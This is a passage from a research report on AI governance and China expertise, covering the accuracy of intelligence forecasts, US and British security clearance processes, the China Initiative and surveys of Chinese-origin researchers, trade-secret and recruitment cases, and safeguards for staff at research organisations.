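Famous failures are a poor guide to analysts' usual accuracy, because correct forecasts are rarely remembered. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned the forecasts probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10 in internal drafts. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

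In 94 percent of their forecasts, the analysts gave the actual outcome a better-than-even chance. Their average squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.074, where zero is perfect. Always forecasting the overall rate at which the predicted events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts were also too cautious. When they called an event likely, it happened more often than the probability they gave. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

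The study leaves out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to mark clearly right or wrong. It also leaves out forecasts without numbers. Mandel and Barnes reran the analysis with each group included, using neutral scores for unclear cases, and the results were only slightly worse. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which could be scored. The forecasters again did well and were underconfident, and the researchers found no sign that easy topics explained it.

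These results deserve considerable weight for political questions that resolve within about a year, such as whether a country will start a war in the next six months. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese AI, because there are few past cases and the technology changes within months. The forecasts were also Canadian, and American agencies may do better or worse.

People outside government can also forecast accurately. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Open-mindedness, political knowledge, training in probability, and working in teams that shared their reasoning all predicted accuracy. A think tank can copy the training and teamwork without secret information.

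### Official findings on the agencies' gaps

The House committee's 2020 review is the most thorough public study of American intelligence on China. Its staff spent hundreds of hours interviewing officers, read thousands of assessments and visited more than a dozen agencies or offices. The committee concluded that the agencies had not adapted enough to China's rise, partly because they had put counterterrorism first since 2001. It expected open-source intelligence to become indispensable and asked for an outside review of how the agencies manage it. But the 2020 review is six years old and covers much more than AI, and the committee has kept over 100 of its recommendations secret.

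Later evidence comes mostly from testimony and legislation. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former national security adviser H.R. McMaster told a House hearing in July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". McMaster and the other witnesses were mainly discussing how to stop China from stealing American technology. Their remarks shouldn't be taken as evidence that agencies know little about Chinese labs, since an agency could be bad at preventing theft and still know a lot about the labs.

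Congress has tried to fix several gaps. The intelligence law for fiscal 2026 has a section on a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence about emerging technologies (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). A House bill for fiscal 2027 would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and renew efforts to reform open-source intelligence (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). The Senate's version would create opportunities to test AI models before release, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). A proposed amendment published in June 2026 would help set collection priorities on advanced AI, including model autonomy, strategic deception and AI that helps build stronger AI (House Rules Committee, 2026).

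A bill shows what its sponsors think is missing, not what an official inquiry has found. Committee reports on bills are more useful because members explain the reasons for each provision and dissenters can add their own views. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes additional and minority views, so it is a good place to look for anything newer than the 2020 review.

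### Getting outside work read, and interpreting secrecy

Agencies read outside research when it tells them something they don't have time to find out. A database of Chinese chip purchases, with the original documents attached, is more useful to them than another essay on great-power competition. The practitioner in The Cipher Brief thought the best intelligence work is often an email or phone call. Outsiders can follow the same approach by sending an analyst one page that starts with the main judgment, gives a probability and lists what would change the judgment.

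Researchers without contacts in the intelligence agencies can start with the officials who use intelligence. If a paper persuades someone at the Commerce Department that a question matters, that official can put it to the agencies. Congressional committee staff can do the same. Analysts may ask researchers detailed questions and share nothing in return, and researchers may never learn whether their work had any effect. Those who interview people in China should think carefully before working with an intelligence agency, because the connection could endanger their interviewees.

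Researchers can infer little about what evidence shows from the fact that it is secret. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap partly because of U-2 photographs that he couldn't discuss in public, so the secret evidence was more reassuring than the public debate. An official who hints at alarming secrets may be right, but may also have seen only part of the intelligence or want support for a policy already chosen. A researcher can ask what kind of evidence it is, how old it is and whether any agency disagrees. If the official can't answer, the researcher should report the claim as that official's view and check whether the paper's advice would still hold if the claim were wrong.

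## Getting a security clearance, and working without one

A researcher needs a security clearance, an official finding that someone may receive classified information, to see secret intelligence. The United States has three levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The most sensitive intelligence requires both a Top Secret clearance and separate permission to see "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI). A clearance can take most of a year to get and limits what its holder may publish, but much AI governance work doesn't require one.

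### From job offer to decision

Suppose a think-tank researcher who once spent a year at a university in Beijing wants to work on chip controls at the Commerce Department. The researcher can't apply for a clearance independently, because the process starts with a job that requires one. Applicants must also be US citizens. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND, describes six steps.

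1. *Job offer.* The agency makes a conditional offer and sponsors the researcher. Companies with classified government contracts can sponsor people too.
2. *Questionnaire.* The researcher fills in a long form, the SF-86, which covers jobs, finances, drug use, travel and foreign contacts. A former flatmate in Beijing who still writes every month would probably belong on it.
3. *First checks.* The agency searches credit, police and other databases. Some agencies then grant an interim clearance.
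4. *Investigation.* The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more than 95 percent of these. Investigators check the form and may interview the researcher and other people, but they don't make the decision.
5. *Adjudication.* An official at the sponsoring agency weighs the file against 13 published guidelines. Some agencies also require a polygraph test, and one agency may accept a risk that another won't.
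6. *Continuous vetting.* Automated checks of travel, finances and criminal records go on for as long as the person holds the job, and the person updates the form every five years.

Appeals differ between agencies. An employee of a Pentagon contractor first receives a "statement of reasons" and can then argue the case before an administrative judge. Either side can take the judge's decision to an appeal board, which checks it for errors but doesn't rehear the case.

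### Waiting times

The latest DCSA figures for contractors' staff, published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, show these waits in days.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

More than half of each wait comes after the investigators finish. Both waits have grown since the first quarter of fiscal 2026, when they were 156 and 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases, and the newer ones probably do too. Someone who has lived in China is more likely than most to be in that tenth, because foreign contacts and extensive travel typically lengthen an investigation, according to DCSA's *FAQs*.

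Government-wide figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, puts the average investigation for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, at 60 days in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), but the investigation is only one stage of the process. Averages for the whole process are also a poor guide for contractors because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains.

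GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, and that much of what the government reported for 2020–24 understated the wait for a clearance. Officials say they have corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards.

The wait could get longer. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The council planned to switch later in 2026 from averaging the fastest 90 percent of cases to averaging all of them, so the published averages may jump even if processing doesn't slow down.

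Many people can start work before the final decision. The council estimates that about 80 percent of those vetted do, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes jobs that need no clearance. An eight-month wait could use up most of a one-year government fellowship, so a researcher offered one should ask before accepting whether they can start early.

### The guidelines that matter most

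Recent reforms have changed the process more than the standards, and ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) still apply. They tell officials to consider the whole person, but also to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the applicant has to persuade them. Four of the 13 guidelines are especially relevant to people in AI governance.

| Guideline | What could raise a concern | What could ease it |
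|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Close friends, relatives or business interests in China | Casual and infrequent contact, or much stronger ties to the United States |
| Foreign preference | Applying for another citizenship, or taking a job with a foreign government | Citizenship that came from birth or parents, or prior approval from the agency |
| Outside activities | Work for a foreign government, organisation or person | Stopping once told that the work is a conflict |
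| Drug involvement | Any illegal use, including marijuana | Time since the last use, and a signed promise to abstain |

Clearance applicants can easily overlook their outside activities. AI governance is an international field, and an American may have to explain a fellowship in Britain or work advising a Chinese institute.

Marijuana use can cause unexpected problems for applicants from California and other states where it is legal, because federal law governs clearances and still bans the drug. Walsh and colleagues' *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (2026) advises that current use is generally incompatible with a clearance, but past use often isn't. Hiding drug use can hurt an application more than the use itself.

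Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone from a security clearance, and the current guidelines don't require dual citizens to renounce their other citizenship or give up their foreign passports. Several departments required one or the other before 2017, so some common advice is out of date.

### Two decisions about relatives abroad

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which decides disputes over contractors' clearances, publishes its decisions without names. *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026) concerned a man in his forties whose wife was born in China and became an American citizen in 2022. Her parents, two aunts, two cousins and a friend still lived in China. The Pentagon objected to these ties and to a drug issue.

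In December 2025 a judge granted the clearance. He settled the drug issue in the man's favour, and the government didn't contest that part. On China, he found that the wife had "minimal contact" with her family, and that the couple's American home, assets of about $400,000 and 12-year-old child far outweighed that contact.

The government appealed, and in February 2026 the board reversed the decision. The wife had cut her video calls with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared that her husband would lose his job. The board gave this little weight, since the relationship itself had not changed. She also spoke every week to a cousin she had grown up with "as sisters", which the judge had left out of his analysis. The board held that an applicant with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion, even if those relatives have no connection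 to the government. It added that the man's own conduct and character were not an issue.

People with ties to countries other than China can face the same burden. *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026) concerned an engineer who had left Russia in 2016 and become an American citizen. He spoke to his elderly mother one to three times a month and had sent her about $5,000 over several years. Witnesses praised his loyalty, and the judge accepted that his ties to the United States were strong, but still refused the clearance. The appeal board upheld the refusal in June 2026, 25 months after the engineer applied in May 2024. That is about three times the average wait for a Top Secret clearance.

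Ties to China don't always lead to refusal. In *ISCR Case No. 15-05618* (2017), a woman received her clearance although her father-in-law lived in China, because neither she nor her husband was close to him. An applicant with contacts in China also succeeded in *ISCR Case No. 17-03450* (2018), but the applicant in *ISCR Case No. 18-00966* (2018) was refused over family connections there. The closeness of the relationship seems to matter more than the number of contacts. Applicants gain little by dropping friends shortly before they apply.

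### The belief about study in China

The US-China Education Trust found that many American students stay away from China because they fear that time there will keep them from getting a clearance, and that this fear hampers agencies' recruiting. The prospect of a longer wait also puts some candidates off. This is good evidence of what students believe and of a problem for recruiters, but it doesn't show that agencies refuse people for having studied in China, and the Trust gives no figures on refusals.

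The published decisions don't show a refusal rate either, because they cover only contractors' cases in which the Pentagon had already objected. They leave out people who studied in China and got a clearance without trouble. In the China cases above, the stated concern was relatives or other contacts rather than a degree.

Studying in China probably seldom decides a clearance application on its own. Walsh and colleagues say there is no blacklist of countries, although the vetting council paid for their work and has an interest in reassuring applicants. The government is unlikely to have used the Boren Awards to send future national-security staff to mainland China if studying there ruled them out. Dennis Wilder, the former CIA official in the Trust's working group, studied Mandarin in Hong Kong, though he began his career when relations with China were friendlier.

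A student in China may still do things that matter for a clearance, such as marrying, making close friends, taking a job with a Chinese state body or breaking a local law. The Trust also warns that Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. It wants agencies to publish more detailed guidance on which activities raise concerns. In the meantime, a student who might want a clearance should keep a record of addresses, travel dates, funding and close contacts, and write down any odd approach when it happens. These details are hard to reconstruct ten years later, and gaps can look like concealment.

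### British vetting and the AI Security Institute

British vetting also depends on a sponsoring job, but it puts more weight on where the applicant has lived. The two main levels are Security Check (SC), for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), for the most sensitive posts. Applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for the past five years for SC and ten for DV, so that officials have enough records to check, but departments can make exceptions.

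DV includes a long personal interview. The UK government's *DV guidance pack for applicants* describes it as voluntary, but anyone who declines can't get the clearance and has to withdraw from the role.

The residence rule affects the UK AI Security Institute because the institute is part of a government department and recruits internationally. A German researcher who moved to London a year ago would normally have to wait four more years for a post that requires SC. A British researcher just back from two years in Beijing could also fall short, even with no close contacts there. An American in the same position could go through vetting straight away, since the American guidelines set no minimum period of residence, but might face harder questions about friends in China. The level of clearance varies between posts, so applicants to the institute should check each advertisement and ask whether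 an exception is possible.

### What a clearance gives and what it costs

The main benefit of a clearance is access to classified information, but a cleared person also needs an agency's sponsorship and a "need to know" the particular information. An official with a Top Secret clearance for work on chip exports has no right to read everything about Chinese military AI. If the official moves to a think tank job that doesn't require access, the clearance becomes inactive, although eligibility lasts for a set period and makes it easier to return to cleared work.

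A clearance opens up jobs in intelligence, defence and parts of the White House. It can also bring credibility with officials, who can discuss classified evidence with a cleared colleague. It helps less in public debate, because the holder can't show readers that evidence.

The most serious drawback for a researcher is usually prepublication review. Everyone who gets classified access signs a nondisclosure agreement. People with access to sensitive compartmented information also agree to submit any writing related to that information for official review before publishing it, and this duty continues after they leave the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without review. Snepp had to hand over the profits, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained classified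 information.

Even harmless work done for the government can be subject to prepublication review. Walsh and colleagues' *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* summarises rules that anyone can read online, but it went through the Pentagon's prepublication office. RAND completed the work in December 2025 and released its companion guide to common questions in June 2026. Editing may account for much of that gap, but a similar delay could make a paper on AI policy obsolete.

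The other large drawback of a clearance is that it can limit contact with Chinese researchers. Cleared staff have to report foreign travel and continuing relationships with foreigners, which makes those friendships harder to keep up. Some Chinese researchers may also stop talking to someone who works for an American security agency. A China specialist whose value comes from those conversations could lose more knowledge than the clearance brings. A specialist in arms control or intelligence has less to lose and more to gain, because much of the evidence in those fields is secret.

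### Useful work that needs no clearance

- *Research on Chinese policy and industry.* Think tanks and universities can do most of this from laws, company reports, procurement notices and interviews.
- *Translation and open-source intelligence.* The material is public.
- *Verification research.* Engineers can design and test ways to check training runs on ordinary chips, and can publish the results for Chinese engineers to examine.
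- *Congressional and state government work.* Many congressional aides draft AI bills without a clearance, and states such as Illinois need people who understand audits of AI companies.
- *"Public trust" posts in federal agencies.* These involve a background check but no classified information.
- *Unofficial talks with Chinese experts.* Participants can usually speak more freely if they hold no secrets.
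- *Policy jobs at AI companies.* Most involve public rules and the company's own information, though some work with defence agencies does require a clearance.

Someone who wants both experience in China and a clearance will usually find it easier to go to China first. A clearance holder may need permission for the trip and would have to report friends made there, while a student can go freely and explain those friendships when applying for a clearance.

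## Chinese-origin and Chinese-speaking researchers under suspicion

Many of the people who could give AI governance the language skills and local knowledge it lacks grew up in China, and American security policy treats them with more caution than almost anyone else. AI companies already depend on them. Seven of the 11 new researchers Meta named when it introduced its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were born in China, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The caution is partly a response to real theft and coercion, but it also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A nervous employer may turn away the only applicant who can easily read a State Council plan.

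### The China Initiative, 2018–22

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government. It never defined which cases belonged to the programme, so the best count comes from journalists at MIT Technology Review. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases against 148 individuals, 130 of whom (88 percent) were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the people and institutions charged had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that criticised the programme, notes that only 19 of the 77 cases included charges related to economic espionage or theft of intellectual property.

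The conviction rate was not final, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American courts could not try them. The 88 percent does not prove bias by itself, since even fair prosecutors would charge many people with Chinese ties in a programme about China. The choice of cases is better evidence that the programme went wrong. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to tell a funding agency about a post or grant in China, which may be an offence but is not spying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and two dozen were prosecuted.

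Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 under the Justice Department's China Initiative. His lab closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, prosecutors dropped all the charges. The department retired the China Initiative name on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

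### Fear and departure

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending. The journal PNAS published the results in 2023.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Wants to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |
| Doesn't feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worries about collaborating with China | 65% |
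| Has thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wants to avoid applying for federal grants (past grant holders only) | 45% |
| Is afraid of doing research | 42% |
| Feels unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

These figures are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The team ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF), an advocacy group that formed in response to Chen's case, and couldn't draw a random sample because nobody has a list of such scientists. Xie and colleagues warn that both biases they identified would exaggerate the harm. The China Initiative was also only one cause of fear. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent named government investigations and 65 percent named anti-Asian hate and violence.

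Earlier surveys found similar levels of anxiety. Science (2021) reported that 64 percent of 123 Chinese faculty members at the University of Michigan felt unsafe. A second survey, of nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 universities, is more useful because it included a comparison group. About 51 percent of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the non-Chinese scientists.

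Far fewer researchers have left than have considered leaving. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the PNAS study, reports that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States moved abroad between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures increased by 75 percent after 2018, but this can't all be the result of the China Initiative, because the number returning to China had been climbing for years as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. The study also identified scientists by surname, so it will have included some with no personal tie to the mainland.

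The career of Zhu Songchun, the Beijing advocate of AGI, shows how hard it is to separate these motives. He ran a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China. Xie and colleagues describe an article, popular on Chinese social media, that thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like him home. But China also gave Zhu his own institute. Newsweek reported in 2023 that his American projects had received at least $30 million in federal grants, some of it while he was setting up a parallel institute near Wuhan. His case can be cited both by people who worry about losing talent and by people who worry about losing technology.

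Scientists who stayed often became warier of working with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* studied the effect of investigations by the main US funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health. Scholars who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their papers had less impact. In interviews with 12 scientists, about half of Chinese heritage, most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

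All of these studies cover university scientists, so it would be wrong to apply their percentages to think tanks. But think tank researchers probably also fear contact with China, and that fear hinders a China analyst more than a biologist, because the biologist can drop a Chinese collaborator and keep working.

### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have tried several times to revive the China Initiative. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the House voted 237 to 180 for a "CCP Initiative" bill in 2024, but the bill went no further. In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the programme's policies. Lawmakers removed the instructions before final passage, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). AASF's *Community Victory* (2026) credits their removal to a campaign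 by more than 1,000 academics and advocates. But in June 2026 a committee sent the full House a new version of the 2024 bill, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Some lawyers think the China Initiative has already returned without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told an AASF panel in June that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Samson (2026) adds in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that most of the investigations Fisher described had not led to charges. Seth (2026) also relies on immigration lawyers and activists in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*. Lawyers and activists see cases early, but only those of people who need a lawyer, so a count of investigations would be better evidence.

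Visa policy has been hard to predict. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Their number has fallen by almost a third, from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 (Simon 2026, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*) to 254,458 in 2025/26. The pandemic and better Chinese universities explain part of the decline. States have added their own rules. A 2023 Florida law required public universities to get state approval before hiring many researchers from China, and academics sued to overturn it. Texas has restricted property purchases by some Chinese citizens since September 2025.

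In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, which had cleared about 3,200 of them in fiscal 2024, according to NewKerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask how many Chinese nationals they employed and how they vetted people with privileged access, as Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports. Banks has since promoted a measure in the defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report possible insider threats.

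In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses that are more than half owned by companies based in China, wherever those businesses operate. The rule applies to customers, not staff, but hostile language about China can affect employees too. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, wrote that his disagreement with the company's statements on China accounted for about 40 percent of his decision to leave.

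The broadest restriction came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign citizen access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026), so it treated a Canadian safety researcher there the same as a Chinese one. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

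Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting that officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but left this out of a June executive order after companies objected. Officials could revive the proposal.

### Theft and recruitment

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as an engineer in 2019, committed the best-known theft from an American AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account. The files covered the chips and software that let Google's data centres train large models. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade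 Secrets* (2026).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts, though people still cite the case as proven espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he offered to help China get world-class computing power. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities linked to an investor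 in Chinese start-ups.

The security case doesn't depend on the espionage counts, because a rival who gets Google's designs can use them whether the thief wanted to serve China or get rich. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for a Washington technology think tank, Tromblay (2025) argues that insiders are the most damaging channel of Chinese espionage and that state talent programmes encourage them.

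Policy researchers are more likely to be approached by a recruiter than to have trade secrets worth stealing. Two proven cases began with ordinary policy work. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, answered an advertisement there for essays on US-China relations and received $120 for one. Chinese intelligence officers later paid him about $70,000 to apply to the State Department and the CIA, and in 2011 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student in public policy, met his recruiters after giving a talk in Beijing in 2015. He then set up a fake consultancy, advertised for analysts, and paid Americans who worked for the government or military to write reports, which he passed to Chinese intelligence. He pleaded guilty in 2020.

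A ban on Chinese citizens would not have stopped either man. A rule that made staff report paid requests from unfamiliar clients might have exposed Yeo much sooner.

### Pressure from Chinese authorities

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. The eleven senators argued that vetting can't solve this problem, because Beijing can intimidate people abroad whatever their loyalties. They have a point, because an honest researcher who passes a background check may still have family in China whom Beijing could threaten.

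Such pressure has reached policy analysts. Vicky Xu, a Chinese-born analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, co-wrote a 2020 report on Uyghur forced labour. Chinese state media and online accounts attacked her personally the next year, and she said the authorities had detained and questioned people close to her in China. In 2024 Amnesty International also published interviews with 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America. Almost a third said that officials had harassed their families over what they did abroad. Amnesty didn't choose the students at random, so the share among all Chinese students could be much lower.

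In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 37 percent gave possible retaliation against family, friends or collaborators as a reason for feeling unsafe. The question covered retaliation by either government, so the figure is not a measure of Chinese pressure. Many Chinese-origin researchers have reason to worry about both governments, since their relatives may face trouble if they criticize Beijing, and they may face trouble themselves in the United States for having contact with it.

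Beijing also restricts researchers inside China. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* describes travel restrictions in 2026 that could keep Chinese AI researchers away from major conferences. AI Tool Briefing is a minor trade site, so a Chinese researcher invited to speak at one of these conferences would be a better source on how strict the restrictions are.

The senators' argument is about leverage, which depends on close relatives or assets in China, so even by their reasoning ancestry is a poor substitute for asking about those ties. An American whose grandparents emigrated from China may have neither, and someone with no Chinese ancestry may have a spouse whose family lives there. Security-clearance reviews already assess such ties person by person under the foreign-influence guideline.

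### Safeguards by role or exclusion by origin

Simon puts the number of college-educated workers of Chinese origin in the United States at more than 750,000. If all 130 people of Chinese heritage in MIT Technology Review's count had been guilty and had lived in the country, they would have made up about one in 5,800 of these workers. Prosecutors don't catch everyone, but even if the true number were 20 times higher, the share would be about one in 290. Excluding people of Chinese origin would therefore turn away hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one. That might be justified for a handful of jobs where one theft would be a disaster, but it makes no sense for a job that consists of reading published documents.

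Employers can't ignore nationality altogether. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Some licence exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, so an employer has to apply for a licence for each person and keep them away from the controlled work until it is granted. The policy is to refuse licences for weapons-related data. These rules don't apply to American citizens or permanent residents, whatever their ancestry, and employment law bans discrimination by national origin.

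*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI companies adapt the technology control plans that defence and chip companies have used for decades. A plan sets out who may see what, and how the company screens, trains and monitors staff. Most staff would need only to have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether those models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would answer questions about travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would go through something close to a security clearance. Companies would also log what staff ask a model and what it answers, because it can produce controlled information on request.

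AI governance organisations can grade their own posts in the same way.

| Work | Main risk | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing published Chinese documents | A slanted or mistaken reading | Chinese text beside the English, and a second reader |
| Interviewing officials or engineers | Someone identifies a source | Names kept apart from notes, with few people able to see both |
| Running private talks between governments' advisers | A leak ends the talks | Written rules on notes, and disclosure of other employers and funders |
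| Testing unreleased models | Controlled information or a security flaw gets out | Export-control advice, a review of contacts, and logs |

Controls on conduct would also have had a better chance of stopping Ding than screening by nationality. Google could have known his nationality when it hired him, but the warning signs came later, when he moved files to a personal account and took a second job. Monitoring isn't foolproof, though it applies equally to employees of every nationality. According to the indictment, Ding disguised the transfers by pasting text into a notes application and saving it as PDFs.

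Employers should ask all staff in a given role the same questions about outside jobs, foreign funding and talent programmes. This is fairer and safer, because an employer that questioned only people with Chinese names would have missed Shriver. Staff also need to know that they can report an odd approach, or a threat to a relative, without losing their job, because otherwise the people under the most pressure have the strongest reason to hide it.

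Researchers with family in China may need practical protection. If they ask, an employer can let them publish without a byline, keep their photograph off its website, or move them from research on human rights to research on chip supply. It shouldn't make these choices for them, because a researcher with no published work under their own name will struggle to get another job. It also shouldn't press anyone to travel to China. If a politician or a state newspaper attacks a member of staff, the employer should be ready to respond publicly and pay for a lawyer.

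Vetting can also go wrong, and the person affected may be the only one who can explain the mistake. California law generally entitles job applicants to request a copy of a background report that an outside firm prepares. A witness told senators that this deters companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to reveal what they know. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher might then lose a post over a mistaken identity or a misread conference invitation. An employer that refuses someone access should at least explain the general concern in writing and let them reply. Even prosecutors, who have far greater powers than an employer, took a year to conclude that they couldn't prove their case against Gang Chen.

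## Deciding how much of this expertise a project needs

People who think about AI strategy disagree about how much they need to know about China and security practice. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has taught for a Chinese university, believes that the effective altruism and AI alignment communities badly underrate this knowledge. He has argued in online comments that most of their members come from a few Western democracies and apply political models that don't fit China. He also doubts it is obvious that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down, though he stresses that he is not a China expert.

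Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, made a similar appeal to philanthropists in 2022, warning that the United States would stumble into bad policies unless someone paid for a new generation of China analysts. He was writing mostly about the risk of war, but thought that work on AI safety suffered from the same weaknesses. By his rough count, which he said could be wrong by a factor of two, about a dozen American researchers outside government studied how the Party's top leaders make decisions, and perhaps five studied Chinese nuclear policy. Schneider himself works in the field he wanted donors to fund.

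On the opposite view, AI strategy depends mostly on technical facts and on incentives that every state shares, so a project needs only a few specialists to check the finished draft. Many papers rely on this view without defending it. The case for MAIM, for example, starts from how any government would react if a rival were about to gain overwhelming power.

In *Lost in translation: why the West keeps misreading China*, the historian Stefan Messingschlager (2025) argues that Western governments misread China despite already employing plenty of Mandarin speakers. The State Department's China office brings together more than 60 analysts, yet Western governments underestimated the scale of internment in Xinjiang and were slow to grasp China's drive to make its own chips. Messingschlager separates competence (data plus language) from expertise (context plus judgment). A competent analyst notices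 that local government debt is rising, while an expert remembers how similar strains disrupted reforms in 1988 and can judge how serious they are now. Officials have trouble using such judgment because they work to short deadlines, gain little by dissenting and see only some of the classified information. He wants outside scholars to challenge them in confidential sessions every quarter.

His examples support only part of this argument. Western headlines misread Xi's 2021 "common prosperity" campaign as a turn towards Maoism. Months later, politicians and investors wrongly took the crackdown on technology companies to mean that the Party would sacrifice private enterprise for political control. But he doesn't show that the Mandarin speakers in ministries made either mistake. If, as he writes, Chinese sources had signalled the chip drive long in advance, a competent reader could have caught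 it. He also lists only failures and doesn't check whether independent scholars like himself did better at the time. Still, his distinction is useful to anyone choosing a reviewer, because fluency is much easier to test than judgment.

### Specialists as forecasters

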